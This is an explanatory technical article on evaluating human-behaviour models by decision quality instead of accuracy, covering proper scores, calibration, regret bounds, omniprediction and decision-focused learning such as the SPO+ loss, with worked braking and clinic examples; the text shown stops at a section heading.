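# Judging models of human behavior by the decisions they enable rather than by predictive accuracy

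## What it means to judge a human model by its decisions

A human model is any model that predicts what a person will do, choose or approve of. A self-driving car uses one to forecast whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A clinic may use one to predict which patients will miss an appointment, and AI companies train models to predict which of two answers a user would prefer. Researchers usually score a human model by its accuracy, meaning how closely its predictions match what people went on to do. But most users want the prediction to help them make a decision. The car uses its forecast to choose between braking and driving on, and a forecast can be close to the truth and still lead to the wrong choice.

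Developers fit a human model to records of past behaviour, then use it to predict what a person will do in a new case. A decision rule, which roboticists call a planner, turns that prediction into an action, and the action leads to an outcome. An evaluator can score either the prediction, by comparing it with what the person did, or the outcome, by measuring how well the action turned out for the people involved. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) study simulated people as practice partners for robots. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, they call the two scores behavioural quality and downstream utility, and observe that developers mostly report behavioural quality.

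The distinction is old in weather forecasting. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard cost model for decisions based on forecasts to Ångström in 1922. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated a forecast's quality (its match with the observations) from its value (the benefit to people who use it to make decisions). In machine learning, *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1998) reports that a model managing a portfolio of 35 Canadian stocks got better results when trained on trading profit instead of squared error.

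### Scores for predictions and scores for decisions

Squared error is the square of the gap between a prediction and the truth, averaged over cases. When the prediction is a probability and the outcome is yes or no, counted as 1 or 0, forecasters call this the Brier score. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so it is large when that probability was near zero. Researchers often score models of human choice this way. Spreading the probability evenly over four options gives a log loss of 1.386. On one such task in *S1CogBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs decision models through psychology experiments, the best open model reached 1.344, and another open model scored 1.552, which is worse than the even guess.

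A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airline that cancels flights based on a forecast, and so needs an 80% forecast of severe weather to mean an 80% chance of it. A calibrated model can still be uninformative, since a forecaster who gives every case the long-run average is perfectly calibrated.

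Many papers report a cruder measure, accuracy, which is the share of yes-or-no predictions that were correct. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common score for yes-or-no predictors at two of the three. Ranking models by accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which is a strange assumption when the model predicts what pedestrians will do.

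Decision loss, the basic quantity for judging a model by its decisions, measures how bad the actual results are when someone acts on a prediction. Regret is the decision loss minus the loss from the best action available given the truth. Regret is more convenient for comparing models because it excludes the loss that nobody could have avoided.

Developers can account for these costs after training a model or during it. In two-stage learning, they first fit the model for accuracy and then feed its predictions into the decision rule. In decision-focused learning, they train the model to reduce the decision loss instead of the prediction error. One such loss is the SPO loss, a form of regret for problems with linear costs. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) describes the predicted numbers in this approach as an intermediate step whose own accuracy is no longer the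 main concern.

The choice between the two methods matters most under misspecification, when no setting of the model's parameters matches how people behave. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses the standard example of a straight line fitted to a curved trend. Some error must remain, and the training objective determines where it falls.

Evaluations also differ in whether a prediction can influence what happens next. Open-loop evaluation scores predictions against a fixed recording that they cannot affect: the pedestrian on the tape crosses at the same moment whatever the model forecast. Closed-loop evaluation scores the behaviour of a system that acts on the predictions as it goes along, so a car that slows early may meet a pedestrian who takes this as an invitation to cross. (In robotics "open-loop" can also describe a simulated person whose movements ignore the robot's, and Jiang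 and colleagues use it in that sense.)

### A car, a pedestrian and two predictors

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and can either brake or continue. Braking incurs a loss of 1, for delay and discomfort, whatever the pedestrian does. Continuing incurs no loss if the pedestrian stays put and a loss of 100 if the pedestrian steps out. If the pedestrian steps out with probability p, continuing has an expected loss of 100p, so the car should brake whenever p exceeds 0.01. This threshold is the loss from braking divided by the loss that braking averts.

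The car meets two situations equally often. In one, the pedestrian is walking along the pavement and steps out with probability 0.02. In the other, the pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and steps out with probability 0.50. Two human models, P and Q, forecast these probabilities, and the car treats the forecasts as correct.

| | Walking along the pavement | Waiting at the kerb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
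| True probability | 0.02 | 0.50 | |
| Forecast by P | 0.005 | 0.50 | |
| Forecast by Q | 0.05 | 0.80 | |
| Squared error of P | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Squared error of Q | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Expected log loss of P | 0.111 | 0.693 | 0.402 |
| Expected log loss of Q | 0.110 | 0.916 | 0.513 |
| Action and expected cost with P | continue, 2 | brake, 1 | 1.5 |
| Action and expected cost with Q | brake, 1 | brake, 1 | 1 |

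P's mean squared error against the true probabilities is about 400 times smaller than Q's. P is better calibrated too, with forecasts that differ from the true frequencies by 0.0075 on average, compared with 0.165 for Q. P also has a lower log loss overall, although Q's is slightly lower on the pavement because P gave the event a probability close to zero there.

P still leads to worse driving. Its forecast of 0.005 is below the threshold, so the car continues past the pedestrian on the pavement, with an average loss of 2 instead of the loss of 1 from braking. Averaged over both situations, the car's loss is 1.5 with P and 1 with Q. A car that knew the true probabilities would brake both times, as the car with Q does, so Q has a regret of 0 and P a regret of 0.5. A stricter standard would be a car that knows in advance who will step out and brakes only for them. Both regrets would then be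 0.74 higher, and the gap would still be 0.5.

Where an error falls matters much more here than how large it is. Q overstates the danger at the kerb by 0.30, but this causes no regret because braking is the right decision at both 0.50 and 0.80. P understates the danger on the pavement by only 0.015, but the threshold lies between its forecast and the true value. Raising P's forecast from 0.005 to 0.009 would improve all three accuracy measures without changing the decision, while raising it to 0.011 would remove all of the regret. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) uses this observation in a training method that filters out the components of the prediction error that are irrelevant to the decision.

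The average loss of 1.5 also doesn't show how P's losses are distributed. With P, the car's loss is 0 or 1 in 99 encounters out of 100, and 100 in the remaining one. With Q, it is never more than 1. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) points out that most methods of decision-focused learning minimise average regret, and proposes minimising the average over the worst cases instead, which may matter most for safety.

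The car does better with Q than with P, but a car with no human model that braked for everyone would do exactly as well as the car with Q. The ranking also depends on the costs. If braking cost 3 instead of 1, the threshold would move to 0.03, and it would be right to continue past the pedestrian on the pavement. The average cost would then be 2.5 with P and 3 with Q. Q beats P only when the ratio of the two costs is between 0.005 and 0.02. P beats Q when the ratio is between 0.02 and 0.05 or between 0.50 and 0.80, and they tie at all other ratios.

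Flores and colleagues describe a result from the 1960s showing that the Brier score, which measures accuracy by squared error, is proportional to regret averaged evenly over every possible cost ratio. Log loss is a similar average that gives extra weight to extreme ratios, such as the car's 1 to 100. P's better squared error is therefore a reason to prefer it for someone who has no idea what the costs will be, but the car's designer has some idea.

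The verdict against P reflects both the model and a decision rule that treats its forecasts as accurate probabilities. If the car braked at any forecast above 0.004, its loss with P would also be 1. Choosing the best threshold for a badly calibrated model has the same effect as recalibrating the model and leaving the threshold alone. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) gives the extreme case of a weather service that is always wrong. Its forecasts would still be quite valuable to a user who prepared for the opposite of each one.

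### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments for judging models of human behavior by the decisions they enable often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The sections below test each claim against theorems, recorded data, simulations, experiments with people and deployed systems.

The mildest claim is that accuracy is an imperfect proxy for decision quality. It requires only that errors of equal size can have unequal consequences, which is hard to dispute. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving*, give examples from robotics. When a robot and a person made tea together, the robot needed a good model of how quickly people understand its movements, but a model of their limb movements would have made no difference. When a robot handed over dishes from a rack, the model of limb movements was essential. They also describe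 a simulated driver who never reacts late or brakes too hard. This model could be adequate for teaching a car to follow traffic smoothly, but a car that used it to predict the vehicle in front would not be defensive enough.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) used similar reasoning in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* to propose planning-aware metrics, which weight a forecasting error by its influence on the car's plan. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) takes the same view of learned simulators of the physical world, and argues that a single score that ignores the intended use is hard to defend. It is still unclear how well predictive accuracy works in practice as a proxy for decision quality. A proxy that picks the right model nine times in ten may be good enough, especially if measuring decisions is slow or dangerous.

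A stronger claim is that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. P and Q prove that this is possible, and Liu gives another example, in which travellers choose between a route with a fixed cost and a route whose cost varies with conditions. The line that fits the cost data much better keeps travellers on the fixed route in conditions where the variable one is cheaper, while a line with a visibly poorer fit puts the switching point almost exactly in the right place.

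Mandi and colleagues note that a model with no prediction error also has no regret. A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions only if it still makes errors, as models of human behavior always do. Some of these reversals come from a poor choice of accuracy measure. Doswell and Brooks point out that a forecaster can raise the share of events detected by predicting the event more often, which hurts any user who loses something from false alarms. Hand-built examples cannot show how often reversals happen with real models of people, or how much worse the resulting decisions are.

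The third claim, that developers should train models on decisions, does not follow from the other two. A developer who finds that P leads to bad driving decisions could keep P and correct its probabilities, or lower the braking threshold. Training on decisions also takes more computation than two-stage learning, because it solves the decision problem again at every step of training. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) concludes that developers should prefer two-stage learning wherever it does not lead to worse decisions. Liu adds a statistical reason for caution, which is that the decision loss discards much of the information in the data. This helps a misspecified model concentrate on what matters, but can slow learning when the model is capable of fitting the truth. Developers must also specify the penalties before training on decisions. A model trained for a braking penalty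 of 1 may be the wrong model if the penalty becomes 3, whereas accurate probabilities would work for both.

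## When accuracy guarantees good decisions and when it does not

A forecast that is close enough to the truth always leads to a good decision. Suppose the largest possible loss exceeds the smallest by M, and the decision rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. The forecast's error can be measured by its total variation distance from the truth, which is the largest gap between the predicted and true probability of any event. (For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the difference between the two probabilities.) The regret is then at most 2M times this distance.

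To derive this, let a be the action that is really best and b the action that the decision rule picks. Write True(a) for the expected loss of a under the true probabilities, and Pred(a) for its expected loss under the forecast. The regret of b splits into three parts:

True(b) − True(a) = [True(b) − Pred(b)] + [Pred(b) − Pred(a)] + [Pred(a) − True(a)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because the decision rule chose b to minimize predicted loss. The other two brackets each compare one action's expected loss under two sets of probabilities. Turning one set into the other moves an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance, and each unit moved changes the expected loss by at most M. Each of these two brackets is therefore at most M times the distance, and adding them gives the factor of 2.

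*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this bound for yes-or-no events. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) proves a bound in the other direction. If a model's probabilities are off by e on average and losses lie between 0 and 1, its regret in the decision it suits worst is at least e²/210. So every imperfect model causes some regret in at least one decision, though possibly very little.

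In the braking example, M is 100. Model P's forecasts are off by 0.0075 on average and Q's by 0.165, so the bound limits P's regret to 1.5 and Q's to 33. The actual regrets are 0.5 for P and 0 for Q. Both are within their limits, but the bound gives only the maximum possible regret, and P did worse despite its lower maximum. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, a developer would need an average error of at most 0.0005.

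That is a demanding target, and developers could not easily tell whether they had reached it. They see what people did but never the true probabilities. They can measure log loss, but its lowest achievable value depends on how unpredictable people are, which nobody knows. Gibbs and Tibshirani also point to a classical result that the average error can fall as slowly as n^(−1/(k+2)) with n examples if a developer assumes only that the probability varies smoothly with k features of the situation. With ten features, halving the error could take about 4,000 times as much data.

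### What an accuracy score averages over

Real models are far from perfect, so developers compare them by their scores. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score and log loss are proper, but absolute error is not. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) illustrates the problem with an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Giving each colour a probability of 0 produces a total absolute error of 1, whichever ball is drawn, while correctly giving each colour one third produces a larger error of 4/3.

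Proper scores are closely connected to decisions. Suppose a user can take a precaution against some event. Taking it needlessly brings a loss of c, and failing to take it when the event happens brings a loss of 1 − c. A user who trusts the forecast takes the precaution whenever the forecast probability exceeds c. Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that essentially every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted average of the losses in these decisions, over all values of c between 0 and 1.

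Levinstein derives accuracy scores from the losses that a forecast of x causes its users. If the event happens, each user with c above x loses 1 − c by not having taken the precaution. If it does not happen, each user with c below x loses c by having taken it needlessly. Adding up these losses with a weight of 2 on every value of c gives (1 − x)² when the event happens and x² when it does not, which is the Brier score. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives log loss. Choosing an accuracy score therefore means choosing how much weight to give decisions at each value of c.

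The car has a cost ratio of 0.01. The Brier score puts 1.5% of its weight on the ratios for which Q is the better model and 33% on those for which P is better. Most of P's lead comes from ratios between 0.50 and 0.80, which would apply only to a driver who considers braking at least half as bad as hitting a pedestrian, a decision nobody faces. Log loss has a similar problem at the extremes, because it separates tiny probabilities that lead to the same action. Levinstein observes that a homeowner buys insurance differently at a fire risk of 0.01 than at 0.0001, but does the same thing at one in a million as at one in ten million.

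Other common measures also imply a choice of decisions. Flores and colleagues explain that the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases, averages over cost ratios. For a calibrated model, each ratio is weighted by how often the model issues the corresponding forecast, so two models can be evaluated on different mixtures of decisions. They propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over plausible ratios, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision. This seems a sensible default for a developer who knows the costs roughly.

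Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case in which following the forecaster with the better score earns a user less. An event happens on half of all days. One forecaster always gives it a probability of 50%, and another says either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.25 (lower is better). A user must bet each day. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and a bet against it wins 0.1 if it doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. Following the constant forecast earns an average of 0.4 a day, and following the bolder one earns 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that no single bounded proper score solves this problem, because some users can still do badly by following forecasts that score well on it.

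As with P, correcting the forecasts would remove the loss. Someone who knew that the event happens 20% of the time when the bolder forecaster gives it a 0% chance would bet on it every day and earn 0.4.

### When one source of information is better for every decision

The statistician David Blackwell developed a way to rank sources of information without fixing the decision in advance. One source ranks at least as high as a second if someone could reproduce the second's signals by adding random noise to the first's. This holds exactly when people who make the best possible use of each source do at least as well with the first in every decision. For yes-or-no outcomes, the first source must miss no more events than the second at any given rate of false alarms. A model that receives all of another model's inputs and uses them correctly always ranks at least as high as the other model.

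A better average score does not establish this ordering, even between calibrated models. Suppose half of the pedestrians at a crossing step out. Sensor R forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 equally often. Sensor S forecasts 0 for the fifth of pedestrians who are sitting on a bench and 0.625 for the rest. Both sensors are perfectly calibrated. As before, hitting a pedestrian carries a loss of 100.

| | Sensor R | Sensor S |
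|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| Average loss if braking costs 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average loss if braking costs 50 | 35 | 40 |

R scores better on both measures. But when braking costs 1, R never gives a forecast low enough for the car to continue, while S lets it pass the people on the bench. This reversal is harder to remove than the one between P and Q, because R has no miscalibration to correct. Neither sensor ranks above the other in Blackwell's ordering, so the choice between them depends on the costs. An evaluator can check for this by plotting both models' losses at every plausible cost ratio and seeing whether the curves cross.

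### Four routes to a reversal

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions when its errors fall near a decision threshold, as P's did on the pavement. Suppose a clinic phones patients whose chance of missing an appointment exceeds 20%. If the model forecasts 19% for patients whose true chance is 22%, the clinic skips calls that were worth making. The regret from such a mistake equals the stakes multiplied by the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Each error near a threshold therefore does little harm unless the stakes are high, but the harm adds up when such cases are common. Using the example of travellers choosing between two routes, Liu concludes that data collected near the point where the routes are equally good are worth more than data spread evenly, because elsewhere the right choice is already clear.

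A model can also predict the wrong quantity accurately. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Omnipredictors* that applies well to booking appointments. A client cancels with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays for between 48 and 60 minutes, with every length equally likely. The mean is about 32 minutes, although no visit ever lasts that long, and the median is 50. A model that predicts the mean exactly has the lowest possible squared error. But if the office loses a minute for every minute that the booked slot is too long or too short, booking the mean wastes 26 minutes on average, while booking the median wastes under 23. A rough guess of 53 minutes wastes about 23, which is still less than booking the exact mean.

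Liu notes that a planner needs only an accurate mean when costs are linear in the unknown quantity, as in choosing the cheapest route, but needs more for problems such as stocking a shop, where shortages and leftovers have different costs. When a model of people predicts the wrong quantity, it often predicts what they will do if left alone, while the decision depends on how much an intervention would change their behavior.

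People may also respond to the decision. The proof of the regret bound and Levinstein's derivation of Schervish's theorem both assume that the probabilities of the outcome are the same whatever the system does. Suppose a car can stop, for a loss of 1, or creep past a pedestrian, for a loss of 10 if the pedestrian steps out. In the recordings, cars pass at normal speed and 0.5% of pedestrians step out. A model that reproduces this figure exactly gives creeping past an expected loss of only 0.05, so the car creeps past. But if 30% of pedestrians take a creeping car as an invitation to cross, the true expected loss is 3. A crude model that forecast 20% for everyone would fit the recordings much worse but would lead the car to stop, which is the better decision.

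A weaker form of the regret bound still holds here, using the largest error for any available action instead of a single distance. Those actions include some that nobody took in the data, so a model can score well on the data and still have a large error for one of them.

Even if people do not respond, an optimiser can pick an option because the model overrates it. Suppose a system can send any of 1,000 messages and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of approval. The best message has a true chance of 90%. One model is exactly right about 999 messages but gives 99% to a message whose true chance is 1%. Another model overstates every message's chance by 10 percentage points. The first model's mean squared error is about a tenth of the second's, but it leads the system to send the message with a 1% chance of approval, while the second leads it to send the best one.

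Ordinary random errors cause a milder version of the same problem. If all 1,000 messages were equally good and the model's errors were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top-rated message would look about 16 points better than it was. Average accuracy describes a typical message, but the optimiser picks the top-rated one, which tends to be more overrated when there are more options to search.

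### Making predictions reliable for many decisions

The strongest general alternative to training a separate model for each task is to make one model's predictions reliable for many decisions at once. Ordinary calibration partly achieves this. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits of a perfectly calibrated model for any user. The average loss that the user expects from the forecasts matches the actual average loss, and no other way of turning the forecasts into actions would do better than acting as if they were correct.

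Real models are only roughly calibrated. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration as the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain by correcting the forecasts before acting. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate this maximum gain if every correction is allowed. Estimating it becomes feasible if corrections must preserve the order of the forecasts. They also prove that isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve from forecasts to observed frequencies, does nearly as well as the best such correction for every proper score at once. This is a simple repair for a yes-or-no model of behaviour, and it would remove P's error on the pavement given enough data.

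With more than two outcomes, full calibration requires checking every combination of probabilities the model might predict, and the data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues propose decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), which ignores differences between predictions that could not change a decision. The average loss computed from the predictions must equal the real average loss for every loss function in a chosen set and every decision rule that is optimal for some loss in that set. Users then know what loss to expect, and cannot do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss in the set. If users choose among at most K actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes. Correcting predictions to meet this requirement also does not increase squared error, up to sampling error.

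Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories, using 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. The gap between predicted and actual loss shrank substantially, but the decisions improved only slightly. They also warn that the guarantee is an average over a population, so a hospital could rely on it when planning for its patients as a group but could not promise any one patient a low expected loss.

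Omniprediction compares one model with models trained separately for each task. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues define an omnipredictor relative to a family of losses and a comparison class of models, such as all linear ones. For each loss in the family, a simple rule must be able to turn the omnipredictor's forecasts into actions that do almost as well as the best model in the class for that loss. Their method relies on multicalibration, meaning calibration within each of many overlapping groups, and covers convex losses that do not change too abruptly. The version that Gibbs and Tibshirani study covers every bounded loss for decisions about a yes-or-no event, including whether to brake. The guarantee is weak if no model in the comparison class does well, and the omnipredictor may have to be more complicated than any model in the class.

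Kleinberg and colleagues introduced U-calibration for forecasts issued one after another, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise. It measures the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs could suffer, compared with acting on the long-run frequency of the event. This benchmark is weak for a human model because a constant forecast ignores everything about the person. But the standard is easier to meet than ordinary calibration. Over T rounds, total regret can grow as slowly as the square root of T, the same rate as for a single known user, whereas no method can keep ordinary calibration error growing that slowly in the worst case.

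Recent results have also reduced the amount of data omniprediction needs. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, preparing for all bounded proper losses takes roughly as much data as learning for one. Multicalibration requires more data, so methods that use it to achieve omniprediction need more than necessary. The most data-efficient general methods used to randomise their predictions, so two identical people could receive different forecasts. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed the randomness with almost no increase in data. Halving the permitted error now takes about four times as much data for omniprediction and eight times for multicalibration. Models of people often have to cover more than two outcomes, which requires much more data. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) cites a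 method for K outcomes under which halving the error takes about 2^(K+1) times as much data, or 32 times for four outcomes.

Omniprediction also doesn't ensure, as calibration does, that users can tell how much loss to expect. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) construct omnipredictors whose average forecast differs from the true frequency by at least 0.25. Users of such a model would still do almost as well as with the best model in the comparison class, but they could badly misjudge their expected loss. A stronger condition, loss outcome indistinguishability, prevents this, and Casacuberta and colleagues prove that it requires a form of calibration. A safety case has to state how often things will go wrong, so the stronger condition seems the right one to ask for.

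These methods deal well with errors near a threshold, including thresholds that the developer did not foresee. They help with the problem of predicting the wrong quantity only if the model predicts probabilities for the outcome that the decision depends on. They do little about people who respond by acting differently, or about optimisers that search for errors, because the guarantees for trained models hold only on average over cases like those in the data.

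Some evidence also suggests that a general-purpose model can serve a user better than one trained on that user's priorities. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays for a user who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Training on an ordinary loss and adjusting the forecasts afterwards gave a lower loss under the user's 99-to-1 weighting than building those weights into training, at every stage and in every run. They found the same pattern in a standard image-classification task. They attribute it to the weights pushing all pneumonia forecasts upwards, which leaves less to gain during training from telling ambiguous X-rays apart. However, they tested a reweighted accuracy loss, which is a different method from training on regret itself.

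## Training a model on the cost of its decisions

Decision-focused learning runs the decision rule inside the training loop. For each past case, the model predicts the quantities that matter for the decision, and the decision rule picks the action that looks best given those predictions. The training program then calculates the regret of that action and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

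### One phone call, two patients

Suppose a clinic has time to phone one of two patients. A call would raise the first patient's chance of attending an appointment by 0.10 and the second's by 0.12, so the clinic should phone the second. The table compares two predictions of these gains.

| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gains | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.30 and 0.60 |
| Total squared error | 0.0005 | 0.2704 |
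| Patient phoned | first | second |
| Regret | 0.02 | 0 |
| SPO+ loss (defined below) | 0.04 | 0 |

Prediction A is off by only 0.01 and 0.02, but it puts the patients in the wrong order, so the clinic's decision is 0.02 worse than the best one. Prediction B is far off for both patients, with a squared error about 540 times as large, but it still leads to the right decision.

Training on regret should therefore move a model away from A, but this is hard to do with gradient descent, the method by which most models learn. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For regret, this calculation multiplies three rates of change: how the prediction responds to the parameters, how the action responds to the prediction, and how the cost responds to the action. The first and third are easy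 to compute, but the second is almost always zero. If the model lowers the first patient's predicted gain from 0.11 to 0.101, the clinic still phones the first patient and the regret is still 0.02. Once the prediction drops below 0.10, the regret falls abruptly to 0 and stays there. The slope is zero on both sides of this jump, so the program can't use it to decide which way to move the parameters. Averaging over many past cases adds more jumps, but the average regret is still flat between them.

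### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, dealt with this by replacing regret, which they call the SPO loss, with an upper bound that has useful slopes. Their SPO+ loss covers problems in which the total cost is linear in the quantities being predicted. Write c for the true costs, ĉ for the predicted costs, w for a decision and w\*(c) for the best decision when the costs are c. In the clinic's case, a gain is a negative cost, so c = (−0.10, −0.12). The decision w is (1, 0) for phoning the first patient and (0, 1) for phoning the second, and c·w is its cost. The two losses are:

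SPO loss = c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

SPO+ loss = max over w of [(c − 2ĉ)·w] + 2ĉ·w\*(c) − c·w\*(c)

For prediction A, ĉ is (−0.11, −0.10) and c − 2ĉ is (0.12, 0.08), so the first term, the maximum, is 0.12. The second term is −0.20 and the third is 0.12, so the three add up to 0.04. For prediction B, the terms are 1.08, −1.20 and 0.12, which add up to 0.

The SPO+ loss can never be smaller than the regret. The true cost of the chosen decision can be split into two parts:

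c·w\*(ĉ) = (c − 2ĉ)·w\*(ĉ) + 2ĉ·w\*(ĉ)

The first part is at most the maximum in the SPO+ formula, because w\*(ĉ) is one of the decisions the maximum is taken over. The second is at most 2ĉ·w\*(c), because w\*(ĉ) is the decision with the lowest predicted cost. The SPO+ loss is also convex in the prediction, so training a linear model on it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

The loss has kinks, where it has no ordinary gradient, but Elmachtoub and Grigas show that a subgradient, which serves the same purpose, is:

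2(w\*(c) − w\*(2ĉ − c))

The program can compute w\*(c) once for each past case before training starts, so each update needs one new solution of the decision problem per case. For prediction A, 2ĉ − c is (−0.12, −0.08), which favours the first patient, and the subgradient is (−2, 2). Moving the predicted costs against it with a step size of 0.005 changes the predicted gains from 0.11 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.11. The clinic now phones the right patient, and the SPO+ loss is 0. (In real training, the step changes the model's parameters, so it also changes the predictions for other patients.)

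With two patients, the SPO+ loss is the second patient's true lead over the first minus twice the predicted lead, or 0 if that is negative. The loss is therefore 0 only when the predicted lead is at least half the true one. If the true lead is 0.02, predicted gains of 0.100 and 0.105 would still result in the right decision but have an SPO+ loss of 0.01.

A substitute for regret is useful only if minimising it also minimises regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ meets this requirement, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything, if the costs can take any value, their distribution is symmetric around the mean, and only one decision is best for the mean costs. They also note that squared error has the same property, and give examples in which SPO+ fails because one of the conditions does not hold.

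Symmetry is a hard condition for models of people to meet. Suppose a call brings 30% of patients a benefit of 10 and annoys the rest, at a loss of 1, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups. The average gain is 2.3, so the clinic should phone. A model trained on squared error would correctly predict 2.3. Expected SPO+ loss is lowest at a predicted gain of −0.5, so a model trained on it would lead the clinic to phone no one, losing an average of 2.3 per patient compared with phoning everyone. SPO+ fails here because most patients are better off without a call, and it gives too little weight to how much the others gain.

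Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee for problems with a finite list of basic options is no stronger than the one for squared error. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, prove that bringing regret within ε of its minimum may require bringing the SPO+ loss within an amount proportional to ε² of its own minimum. Halving the guaranteed regret therefore means cutting the excess SPO+ loss to a quarter. They cite a result with the same ε² relationship for squared error. When the set of allowed decisions has a smoothly curved boundary, as in some portfolio problems, halving the excess SPO+ loss is enough.

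### Smoothing the decision and learning the loss

Another remedy is to keep regret as the loss and smooth the decision problem during training. Suppose the clinic could split its call between the patients, giving a share s to the second, and subtracted a penalty of 0.05(s − 0.5)² from its objective for an uneven split. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best share of 0.5 plus ten times the second patient's predicted lead. Under prediction A the lead is −0.01, so the share is 0.4 and the regret is 0.012. Raising the lead by 0.001 raises the share by 0.01 and lowers the regret by 0.0002, so the regret now has a slope that training can use.

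This method is called implicit differentiation because it differentiates the equations that any best decision must satisfy. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) lists it alongside unrolling, which differentiates through each step of the solver's calculation. This kind of differentiation also lets researchers train models of attackers in security games, where a defender decides how to spread patrols.

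Smoothing trains the model on a slightly different problem from the one it will be used for, since the clinic cannot make 40% of a phone call. The slope is also still zero when the predicted lead is larger than 0.05 in either direction, because the share has then reached 0 or 1. A larger penalty would widen the range where the slope is not zero, but it would make the smoothed problem less like the real one.

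Adding random noise to the predictions has a similar effect. If the program adds noise to both predicted gains and then phones the patient with the higher total, the probability of phoning the second patient changes gradually with the predictions. With Gumbel noise, a common type, on a scale of 0.01, the program phones the second patient 27% of the time under prediction A, and a small improvement in the prediction raises that share. This approach needs only a solver that returns the best decision, so it also works for problems with whole-number decisions, such as assigning staff to shifts.

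The noise has to be on roughly the same scale as the predictions, and *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (Spitzer and Sanson, 2026) shows that training can upset this balance. The paper uses a stability radius, the largest change in the predicted costs that is certain to leave the decision unchanged. The radius is about 0.007 for prediction A and 0.21 for prediction B, and it grows in proportion to the predictions. Multiplying both of A's predicted gains by 100 would not change the clinic's decision or its regret, so training on regret does not keep the scale fixed. But noise of 0.01 would then almost never change the decision, and the slope would disappear. If the predictions shrank instead, the decision would depend almost entirely on the noise.

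Spitzer and Sanson find a related problem with SPO+. When the predicted costs are tiny compared with the true ones, 2ĉ − c is close to −c, and the subgradient no longer depends on what the model predicted. When the predicted costs are very large, the subgradient depends only on the difference between the model's decision and the best one, so the model learns to copy the best decision regardless of how much each mistake costs. To address this, they rescale the predicted costs before adding noise, either to a fixed length or to a length below some limit. They report better results on standard shortest-path and matching problems, but they also say the instability is neither systematic nor easy to observe, and they built a separate experiment to produce it. Rescaling is harmless only if the model predicts every cost in the problem. For example, a car that compares a predicted risk with a fixed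 braking loss of 1 could change its action if rescaling doubled the prediction.

A program can also learn the loss function itself. Liu's 2026 tutorial describes locally optimised decision losses, which Shah and colleagues developed. For each past case, the program tries various predictions, uses the solver to find the regret of each, and fits a simple convex function to the results. It then trains the model on that function. In the clinic's case, the fitted function would penalise errors in the difference between the two gains and barely penalise errors that raise or lower both together. Fitting a separate function for every case takes many calls to the solver, so a later version trains one model to produce the loss for any case from its features. Other researchers train a neural network to imitate the solver, which speeds up training but adds the network's errors to the training signal.

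### When the records show only one outcome

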